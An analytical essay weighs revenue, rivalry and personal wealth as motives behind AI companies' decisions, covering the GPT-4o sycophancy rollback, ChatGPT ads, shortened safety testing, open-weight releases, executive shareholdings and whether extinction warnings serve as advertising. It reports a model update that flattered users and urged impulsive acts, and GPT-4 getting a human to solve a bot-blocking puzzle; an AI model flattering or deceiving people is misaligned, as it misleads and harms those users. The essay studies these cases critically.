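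### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

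OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

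A modest change in how much users' votes count in training can push a model towards flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but two points lower in users' votes. If the votes make up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training favours it.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone than about flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

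Revenue partly explains OpenAI's behavior. The company said in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*, so it had good reason to care whether users approved. But it withdrew a version of ChatGPT that its test users had liked within days of releasing it, probably before many people could have cancelled. Fear of a scandal might explain the withdrawal.

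A measurement error explains both the launch and the withdrawal. Staff trusted their measurements until wider use contradicted them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the company's longer explanation to a good report on a technical outage. But OpenAI wrote that explanation itself, and an honest mistake was the least embarrassing explanation it could have given.

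There is less evidence of haste. OpenAI mentions no deadline, and it is not clear that more time would have changed which evidence it trusted. But haste might explain why OpenAI had not built a sycophancy test, since it had released five major updates to the model in under a year.

The measurement error probably best explains this launch, and revenue probably best explains why the error favoured flattery, since a company that sold tax software would have measured something else. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when users like the model in trials. Holding back an update that had tested well with users would be fairly strong evidence that the company had corrected more than the measurement.

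### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States for adults on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits and supplement its income from businesses and subscribers.

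The test grew quickly. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records a decision on 26 March to expand beyond the United States and a plan on 7 May to include Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Within about two months, annualised advertising revenue reached $100 million, only 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's annualised total of about $25 billion. Google sells more than $80 billion of advertising in a quarter, so OpenAI must have been attracted by what ChatGPT's advertising might become.

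OpenAI had both its stated reason and a financial reason to show advertisements. A free user costs *cu* and brings in no revenue without advertising, so a company can afford to serve many more free users once advertisers pay for them. The limits OpenAI put on advertising are better evidence of its motives. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers, and that it would not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18 or near topics such as health and politics. These exclusions cost it some income, though perhaps not much, since many advertisers avoid such topics anyway and OpenAI already faced lawsuits over harm to users.

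OpenAI also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders can hardly check whether it keeps this promise. Even if it does, a team with a target for advertising income or daily users could increase the time people spend without aiming to. In March OpenAI reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those results covered only a few weeks, and it had relied on misleading short-term measures in April 2025.

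In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI later said that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. If those blur the line between ads and answers, that would be evidence against the claim that trust comes before revenue.

### Testing time and launch dates

A new model earns the most while it is among the best available. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week a release is delayed therefore costs them money. Anthropic accepted some of that cost by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this restricted release as a head start for defenders against cyberattacks.

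Most of the financial pressure to cut safety testing comes from rivals, because a delay costs much more if it shortens a model's most profitable period than if it only postpones it. Suppose a model would earn an extra $100 million a week for 16 weeks, until a rival matches it. If the rival's launch date is fixed, four more weeks of testing cost the developer $400 million. If the developer would get its 16 weeks whenever it launched, the same delay only postpones $1.6 billion by four weeks, which costs about $12 million at an annual interest rate of 10 per cent.

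In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, and quotes one who called this reckless.

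A shorter test can be as good as a longer one if staff have automated parts of it or already know a similar model. But people involved said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. The report is therefore good evidence that testing was rushed, but weaker evidence of why, because the explanation relies on what unnamed sources said about the company's aims.

AI launches have become so common that many would fall close together by chance, even if companies weren't reacting to rivals. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses a list of 223 releases by ten developers, including 63 by OpenAI. If all developers launched at random at the rates in the title, and OpenAI's share stayed the same, the chance of a rival launching in the week after an OpenAI release would have risen from about 26 to 72 per cent. This makes it harder to tell from timing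 alone whether one launch prompted another. S&P Global (2026), for example, says Google's Gemini 3 set off a flurry of announcements in late 2025, first Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2.

Google's releases in autumn 2026 present the same difficulty. By 18 November, it had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At one release every four days, its rivals would have launched about eleven models in that time, so each Google launch would have come close to a rival launch that could be cited as its cause. Several of the four models also belonged to the Gemini 4 family, and a company may well release related models together because it developed them together.

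Faster releases could also mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked this idea against release dates in June and found that two laboratories were accelerating and three were not. Either better tools or stronger competition could make a company release more often, so that pattern can't show which is the cause.

A proper test would start from the chance *h* that a developer launches on a given day:

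*h* = *h*₀(*τ*) exp(*βR* + *γS*).

Here *h*₀ is the usual chance of a launch *τ* days after the developer's last one, *R* is 1 if a rival has launched in the past week and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the season, such as the weeks around big conferences. If *β* is above zero, a developer is more likely to launch in the week after a rival does than the season and the time since its own last launch would predict.

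Even that would not prove that companies were reacting to each other, since a new generation of chips could make several of them ready at once. Researchers would need to know when training finished, and they would need cases where a rival's date moved for an unrelated reason, such as a court order. A developer that was reacting would finish training when it had planned to, then shorten its testing or release a model it had been holding back. The test would also have to include launches just before a rival's expected date, because OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference.

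Nobody seems to have published such a test for frontier developers. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* comes closest. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, but it examines whether regulation delayed them in Europe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) estimates how often eight developers improve on their own best benchmark scores, which would help establish *h*₀. *Racing to Release* (2026) studies competition, but among people who adapt open models on Hugging Face. Adapted models got less recognition when more competitors appeared around the same time, which gives their makers a reason to avoid releasing at the same time as others. A frontier developer trying to draw attention away from a rival would instead release close to the rival's date.

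### Giving models away

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Keenable could confirm this for 61 of the 223 releases. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, so the developer cannot charge for every use. It can still profit by selling something people need in order to use the model.

A hypothetical cloud company's customers buy 12 − *P* million units of AI work, where *P* is the combined price in dollars of the model and the computing for each unit. Computing costs the company $2 per unit to provide. If another firm charges $4 per unit for the model, the cloud company maximizes its profit by charging $5 for computing, which sells 3 million units and earns it $9 million. If an equally good model is free, it can charge $7, sell 5 million units and earn $25 million. It would therefore gain from giving away such a model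 if the model cost it less than $16 million. Its customers would also gain, because they would pay $7 per unit instead of $9, but the firm that used to sell the model would lose revenue.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, closely resembles this example. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points out that Amazon can give Ergo away and still make money running it. Ergo also advertises the chips that Amazon designs. Other cloud companies could run the free model too, which weakens the plan. IBTimes' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) reports that a company selling access to AI models needs a separate deal with Amazon if its group earns more than $20 million a year. A wish to protect Amazon's cloud business would explain that condition better than a belief in openness would.

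Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, gave another reason, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race* (2026). He said that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model. That overstates the gap, since Nvidia and Meta offer them, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. According to Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*, those two were the first OpenAI models on Amazon's cloud, so releasing them for free gave OpenAI access to a rival's customers.

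Ergo could also take sales from Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large shareholder, but the risk seems small so far. Ergo scored 65 on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it competes mainly for cheaper work.

Meta openly gave commercial reasons for releasing its models. In a 2024 letter defending open models, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue. Free models also limited what OpenAI and Google could charge, and encouraged outside programmers to build on Meta's technology. Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which mostly affected its largest competitors. Zuckerberg now expects direct income from Muse, so if commercial motives explain Meta's releases, the company should keep more of its best models to itself. Continued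 releases would make it more plausible that Meta believes in openness.

Mistral, a French developer, has released the weights of some models, including its flagship Mistral Large 3, and sold others, such as Mistral Medium 3, only as a service. Free models help a small company attract developers, and they appeal to European customers who don't want to depend on an American supplier. Mistral seems to decide case by case which models it can afford to give away.

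Open weights help Chinese developers with foreign customers who are reluctant to send data to China, because those customers can run the models on their own machines. But open weights also let other companies take income from the models. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) notes that Amazon already offers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI on its cloud. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, so Amazon's reasoning applies to it too.

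National policy is part of the explanation in both China and the United States. China's government encouraged open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. In the United States, a congressional commission recommended in November 2026 restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive systems unless independent evaluators had checked the safeguards. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on advanced AI, said that customers wanted American models because they were unsure about regulation and continued access to foreign ones. Policy therefore created a market for Amazon, so policy and money are not competing explanations in its case.

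Free, open models have hurt the leading developers less than some people expected. In 2025 the technology analyst Mary Meeker warned that general-purpose language models looked like a commodity business, in which buyers simply choose the cheapest supplier. A year later Anthropic still had a margin of about 66 cents on each dollar of sales. Open models trail the best closed ones, so they seem to lower the price of older abilities more than that of the newest ones.

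DeepSeek is the hardest of these developers to explain by revenue. It has no large cloud business that open models could bring customers to, and it releases its main models, not just lesser ones. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that open source was more about culture than commerce, and that it earned a company respect. Respect also has commercial value because it helps to recruit researchers, but a company interested mainly in near-term income would probably have kept more of its work to sell.

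## Personal wealth as a motive, and how observers misjudge it

A company's revenue reaches the people who run it mainly through the value of their shares. Dario Amodei's salary in 2025 was $654,167. After Anthropic's listing in November 2026 he held about 237 million shares, so a one-dollar rise in the share price added more than 360 years of that salary to his wealth. Critics who say that AI executives are in it for the money usually have fortunes like this in mind. Filings and court testimony now make it fairly easy to work out who gains from a decision, but it is much harder to know whether the gain was the reason for it. Psychologists have found that people tend to misjudge this in one particular direction.

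### What the shares reward

The Anthropic figures below date from around its listing, at $83 a share, and Greg Brockman's from May 2026.

| Who | What they hold | When they can sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of Anthropic's seven founders | about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion | a little at the listing, most of the rest after up to a year |
| Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief | 9.5 million shares, nearly all as options, worth almost $0.8 billion | in stages |
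| Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees | $232 billion between them | in stages, starting on the first day of trading |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | nearly $30 billion | OpenAI has no public market for its shares |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | no shares, by his own account | |

The employees' total comes from *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). It averages about $44 million per employee, or about $17 million if that total includes the founders' shares. Early recruits probably hold far more than recent ones.

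Annual pay is a poor guide to what an executive has at stake. Financial Express reports that Rao received only $720,250 in 2025 and no new shares. But in 2024 he received 14 million options, each a right to buy a share for $1.30. An option's value rises with the share price but can't fall below zero, so it can encourage risk-taking. At a share price of $83, that effect has almost disappeared, because Rao's options now gain and lose value much as shares do.

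Some awards also gave Anthropic's leaders a reason to want a listing. In June 2025 Amodei received 1,717,000 restricted stock units (promised shares that become the holder's over time), which he could collect only if the listing went ahead. They were worth about $143 million at the listing price. That is less than 1 per cent of his holding, so they hardly explain why Anthropic went public. An employee whose whole holding carried such a condition would have had a much stronger reason to want the listing.

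Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many, so the largest shareholder may not have the strongest financial motive. A common version measures the value of wealth *w* as ln *w*, which means that losing 1 per cent of one's wealth matters equally at any level. Suppose a cautious decision cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent. A founder would lose about $200 million and an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000, but by this formula the two losses would matter equally to them if shares were all they owned. The formula may well overstate how much billionaires care, since they can hardly spend what they have. In that case the founder might have the weaker motive, despite having far more power over the decision.

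Most employees can't move the share price through their own work. Their shares matter more when they act together, as OpenAI's staff did in their 2023 revolt, while a share sale was pending.

### When people can sell

A shareholder who plans to sell on a particular day cares about the price on that day. Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares at the listing, according to Financial Express. That number is $250 million divided by $74, the middle of Anthropic's proposed price range, so the founders seem to have chosen a dollar amount first and calculated the number of shares from it. At the final price, each received about $280 million before tax for 1.4 per cent of their shares.

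Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days before they sell, and many must wait 60 days. This makes it hard to trade on inside information, but it doesn't stop an executive from timing good news to arrive just before a scheduled sale.

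Executives at other companies appear to time good news for when they can sell shares. In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (2018), Alex Edmans and colleagues studied months in which American chief executives were due to receive shares they could sell. Companies released more news that they weren't required to disclose in those months, and the extra news was mostly good. Boards had usually set the dates years earlier, so the news can't have determined the dates.

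Anthropic's schedule for releasing locked-up shares would allow a similar test. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which used an earlier version of the prospectus, lists a release of up to 3 billion shares two trading days after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. If personal wealth influences the timing of launches, Anthropic should launch more often than usual before such dates. That motive could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary wish to report a good quarter.

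Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had already been able to sell some of their shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback that let people with two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for outside investors to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of staff shares, at a valuation of about $350 billion. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* adds that OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in 2025, when investors valued the company at $500 billion.

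These sales probably give staff conflicting incentives. An engineer with $2 million in the bank can afford to resign or to object to a launch. But the service requirement gives staff a reason to stay, and before each sale everyone who plans to sell has an interest in a high valuation.

### Brockman's journal in court

*Musk v. Altman*, tried in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, produced unusually direct evidence of what one executive thought about money. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of exploiting a charity to get rich. He asked for more than $100 billion in damages and the removal of both men. OpenAI answered that he wanted to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI. Musk's request that the money go to OpenAI's nonprofit doesn't refute that claim, because removing the two men would have helped xAI even if he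 received nothing.

Musk's lawyers obtained a private journal that Brockman had kept since 2010. In September 2017, during the founders' dispute with Musk over who would control OpenAI, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same entry, quoted in *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he called this the only chance "to get out from Elon". By the time Brockman testified, his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, and Newsday (2026) reports that he had put none of his own money into the company.

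Brockman told the jury that he had been weighing whether to accept Musk's terms or build a company without him. He said that if he could reach a billion dollars, he would feel "good" and would not mind which path they took. He also said the entry was about which choice would make him want to get up and work. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, then asked repeatedly why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. According to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*, Brockman spoke of the work he and his colleagues had done since Musk left, and said they had created the best-funded nonprofit in history. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question". Of his fortune, Brockman said, "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

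OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published before the trial, accused Musk of picking out snippets that read differently in context. Brockman called his journal a stream of thoughts that sometimes contradicted each other (AIChief's *We are now discussing Brockman's journal*). Some entries are ambiguous. In November 2017, when he and Ilya Sutskever were discussing how to remove Musk from the board, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt" (AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI according to Greg Brockman*). Musk's lawyers used these lines against Brockman, but he could equally have been talking himself out of the idea.

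The journal is better evidence than the testimony, because Brockman wrote it for himself years before anyone sued. It shows that he was thinking about his own wealth when the founders were choosing OpenAI's legal form, but not that he would have chosen differently with no money at stake. If his explanation is right and a billion dollars was enough, further wealth should have mattered little to him once he had it. That is hard to reconcile with his keeping the other $29 billion, unless he values the influence that comes with the shares or means to give them away later.

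Altman, by contrast, has repeatedly said that he owns no shares in OpenAI, although Molo argued in closing that Microsoft's $13 billion had let both men enrich themselves (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Anyone who explains Altman's decisions by personal wealth therefore has to identify another way he could profit, such as through his outside investments. Reddit, in which he was a large shareholder, agreed in 2024 to license its content to OpenAI.

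On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day. The court therefore never decided whether those claims were true or whether greed had corrupted OpenAI.

### Money refused and money promised

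Some people in the industry have been willing to lose a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and expected to lose his shares, which The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million and which he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the shares.

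His refusal is a costly signal, an action that is evidence of a motive because someone without that motive would not accept the loss. He thought the money was gone when he refused, so getting it back later does not weaken the signal. The refusal rules out personal wealth as his reason about as firmly as any single act could, though a wish to be free to speak might come from conscience or from ambition. The agreement is also the clearest known case of an AI company using shares to influence what people do.

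The Anthropic founders' promise is much larger in dollars. In January 2026 Amodei announced in an essay on the risks of AI that all seven would give away 80 per cent of their stakes, which came to about $112 billion at the listing price. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not fixed the recipients, the amounts or the dates.

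Making a public promise carries some risk, because breaking it would be embarrassing, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than handing over the shares. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. A founder who kept the promise in full would still have about $3.9 billion. Kokotajlo was ready to lose a similar proportion of his wealth, but for him the loss would have changed how his family lived.

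Amodei's older promise is harder to attribute to public relations. According to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report, he was still a student in 2010 when he joined Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so he can't have joined to impress its investors. But membership doesn't guarantee honest dealing, since Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, was also a member.

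A sincere pledge can leave the financial incentive as strong as before. If Anthropic's share price rises by a dollar, a founder who intends to honor the pledge has about $190 million more to give away and $47 million more to keep. Someone who believes the donations will save lives might care more about the share price than someone who only wants the money for themselves. The pledge is therefore some evidence against greed, but it gives little reason to expect founders to sacrifice revenue.

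The founders would not lose much power by giving away their shares, either. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each founder keeps a say over the founders' controlling share as long as they hold at least 2 per cent of their stock.

Completed gifts are better evidence than pledges. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. Amodei votes about 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, accounts from which money can go only to charity. If he donated them, he has given up some $384 million, or about 2 per cent of what he would otherwise hold. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme, but the company adds up to three shares for each one they give, so an employee can send $4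 million to charity by giving up $1 million. The match increases what charities receive but makes the gifts slightly weaker evidence of the givers' motives. The founders will be free to transfer their remaining shares by November 2027 at the latest, and observers will then be able to compare their actions with their pledges.

### What people assume about other people

Outsiders who judge these motives have a bias of their own, which Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, calls the extrinsic incentives bias. People think others care more than they themselves do about pay, job security and other outward rewards, and less about learning or doing something worthwhile.

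Heath cites a survey of 486 Americans preparing for the law school entrance test. Asked why they wanted to be lawyers, 64 per cent said the work appealed to them intellectually or the law had always interested them. Only 12 per cent thought this was true of their peers, and 62 per cent said their peers wanted the money.

He then ran four studies, the first with 74 business students in Chicago. They ranked eight motives for themselves and predicted how three other groups would rank them. Those who predicted well won $10. Only 22 per cent put an external reward first for themselves, but 85 per cent expected a bank's customer service staff to do so. On average the students predicted that these employees would rank pay first, whereas the employees ranked it seventh. Only 12 per cent of the students won the $10, but 62 per cent would have won it by assuming that everyone else's rankings matched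 their own.

One explanation is vanity, since wanting to do worthwhile work sounds nobler than wanting money. In his second study, Heath had 47 students rate how admirable each motive was, and the bias remained when he separated this from how outward the motive was. In the third, 94 students judged different ways of describing the same reward, such as a $1,000 bonus presented as a down payment on a car or as a sign of the company's respect. They thought descriptions stressing outward benefits would work better on other people than on themselves.

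The fourth study took place at a Citibank call centre, where people knew each other and worked together every day. Heath surveyed all 25 managers and 29 customer service representatives. The managers had chosen about three representatives from each team: one they thought cared especially about things like pay and schedules, one they thought cared especially about things like learning and helping customers, and one who seemed typical. Everyone rated ten motives for themselves and then predicted the ratings of particular colleagues.

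Managers and representatives both expected their typical co-worker to care more about outward rewards than they did, and representatives expected this even of a friend. For each extra point on the scale of how outward a motive was, managers' ratings for a typical fellow manager rose by about 0.7 points relative to their ratings for themselves. But managers thought the representatives they had picked as keen on learning were much like themselves, and representatives thought the same of their managers. Managers were most wrong about the people they had picked as concerned with pay, who cared much less about outward rewards than the managers predicted.

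Heath suggests that outsiders can easily see pay, while the people who receive it get used to it. His students also made a larger error about classmates whose jobs they would have disliked, apparently because they couldn't imagine doing such work for its own sake. Both ideas apply to AI. Anyone can look up what Anthropic's founders are worth, but not how much a problem fascinates an engineer, and someone who would hate building these systems may find it easiest to believe that the builders do it for the money.

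Still, the studies compare people's predictions with what others said about themselves, and no participant stood to gain $20 billion. A call-centre worker who ranks pay seventh might rank it higher if the sum were that large.

### Expecting selfishness can produce it

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported a similar pattern in 1998. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes their example of blood donation, in which people believe that payment would lead many more people to volunteer but would hardly affect their own decision. Miller later argued that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect others to be selfish behave more selfishly themselves.

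People dislike being exploited, so a person willing to cooperate will often stop if they think everyone else is out for themselves. Their withdrawal then confirms what the others believed. Similarly, a company that assumes its researchers want money will offer them shares, and may end up with more researchers who do. In the race between AI developers, a leader who thinks rivals care only about profit has less reason to trust an offer to slow down.

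People also find selfish explanations easier to believe. They rarely suspect a hidden motive when someone admits to self-interest, so people sometimes describe a generous act as good for themselves. Ylikoski gives the example of charities that raise more by offering candles in return for a donation, even though donors would never buy the candles in a shop. An AI executive who tells investors that safety is good for business may be doing the same. If so, the company could care more about safety than its public commercial reasons suggest.

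### Why self-reports don't settle it

Executives' own accounts of their motives may still be wrong. Most people rate themselves above average on good qualities, and Heath found that his subjects sometimes thought their own motives were nobler than other people's. Executives also have reason to sound idealistic, because it helps them recruit staff and reassure regulators. Brockman said that pay came second while he was a defendant in a case that could have led to him losing his job.

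On its own, the lawyers' survey leaves wide uncertainty about how many applicants were drawn by interest in the law. If they all answered honestly about themselves, the true share was 64 per cent, and their view of their peers was far too cynical. If most were flattering themselves, the true share could have been close to the 12 per cent they guessed for others. However, self-flattery may be weaker than people assume. Ylikoski cites a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, in which people expected their spouses and teammates to claim more credit for good results than blame for bad ones, but the spouses and teammates claimed too much of both.

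Heath admits that his studies do not prove which side was wrong, though he thinks it was probably the observers, because they only had to predict what others would say. Even if he is right, he measured an average error across many people. The managers at Citibank overestimated how much their staff cared about pay, but some of those staff may still have been there for the money. The error is a good reason to distrust a charge of greed based only on the size of someone's fortune. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a charge based on a journal entry, and no reason to dismiss evidence that an executive changed a launch date to suit a share sale.

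## Commercial explanations of public warnings and calls for regulation

Critics also suspect a financial motive when AI executives talk about danger. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. People rarely say such things about a product they sell, and two commercial explanations have become popular. One is that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product's power or draw attention away from harm that AI already does. The other is that companies ask for regulation to burden smaller rivals. Critics often make both charges at once, but the two are hard to reconcile, because burdening rivals requires the binding rules that a company trying to distract lawmakers would hope to limit.

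### Warnings as advertising or distraction

The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and says that Altman and his peers have moved on from warning about human extinction to warning about job losses. Executives who say that AI will replace office workers are telling employers how much they could save, but warning that AI may escape human control is a poor way to sell it to a bank, because it implies that the product might not follow instructions.

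OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 is good evidence that a company can exaggerate. The card, a document on the model's testing and failures, described how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. The article suggests that companies scare the public because it is free advertising, and notes that they publish system cards voluntarily. Publication was voluntary in 2023, but since January 2026 California has required frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model.

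The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". His main example is "When AI Builds Itself", the Anthropic Institute's June 2026 essay on AI that designs its successors. In *Dear AI Companies*, he compares the essay to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop and to try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

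Newport doesn't consider that a company might believe its warnings and carry on anyway. In the race models, such a company expects others to build the technology if it stops, so by stopping it would lose the prize and hardly reduce the danger. That reasoning may be wrong, or suspiciously convenient, but it is sincere. Oil companies also kept selling fuel after their own scientists had predicted global warming, though they did not publicize the prediction.

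According to the distraction argument, the warnings are aimed at a different audience, politicians. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) says that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives point to future threats. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She also praised voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States, and Kayser-Bril says that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

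But legislators also added duties to the Act for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission can now fine companies that break them. If executives talked about extinction to avoid regulation, the tactic partly backfired. The idea that AI could cause extinction was also not new to governments. Kayser-Bril says that American documents from around 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but a White House report from October 2016 mentioned human extinction, though it advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on policy.

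In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. A legislature might behave differently because it has time to consider only a limited number of bills.

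### Which companies warn, and when

If warnings are advertising, they should come from companies with a frontier model to sell and become more frequent before a launch or a funding round. If they are meant to distract from present harms, they should come from the companies with the most to lose from rules on those harms, at times when lawmakers are debating such rules.

Meta is a problem for the distraction argument. It has as much to fear from rules on present harms as any developer, yet Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. Kayser-Bril himself reports that in a recent trial over addictive products, experts from Meta and YouTube called the evidence too weak, as tobacco companies used to. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the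 developers' fears a "distraction" and said that laboratories that can't contain their experiments should close.

The silence of Meta and Nvidia is weaker evidence against the advertising argument than it may seem, because AI companies sell to different audiences. Meta earns its money from advertisers, who don't care whether its models are powerful enough to be dangerous. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would lose sales if they slowed down. Anthropic, by contrast, tries to attract business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. Warnings might therefore help Anthropic's sales but not Meta's. If so, the advertising argument applies to only one or two companies, not to the AI industry as a whole.

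The fear of advanced AI is much older than any of these companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. The companies didn't invent the idea to sell chatbots, but they could still be using it to do so.

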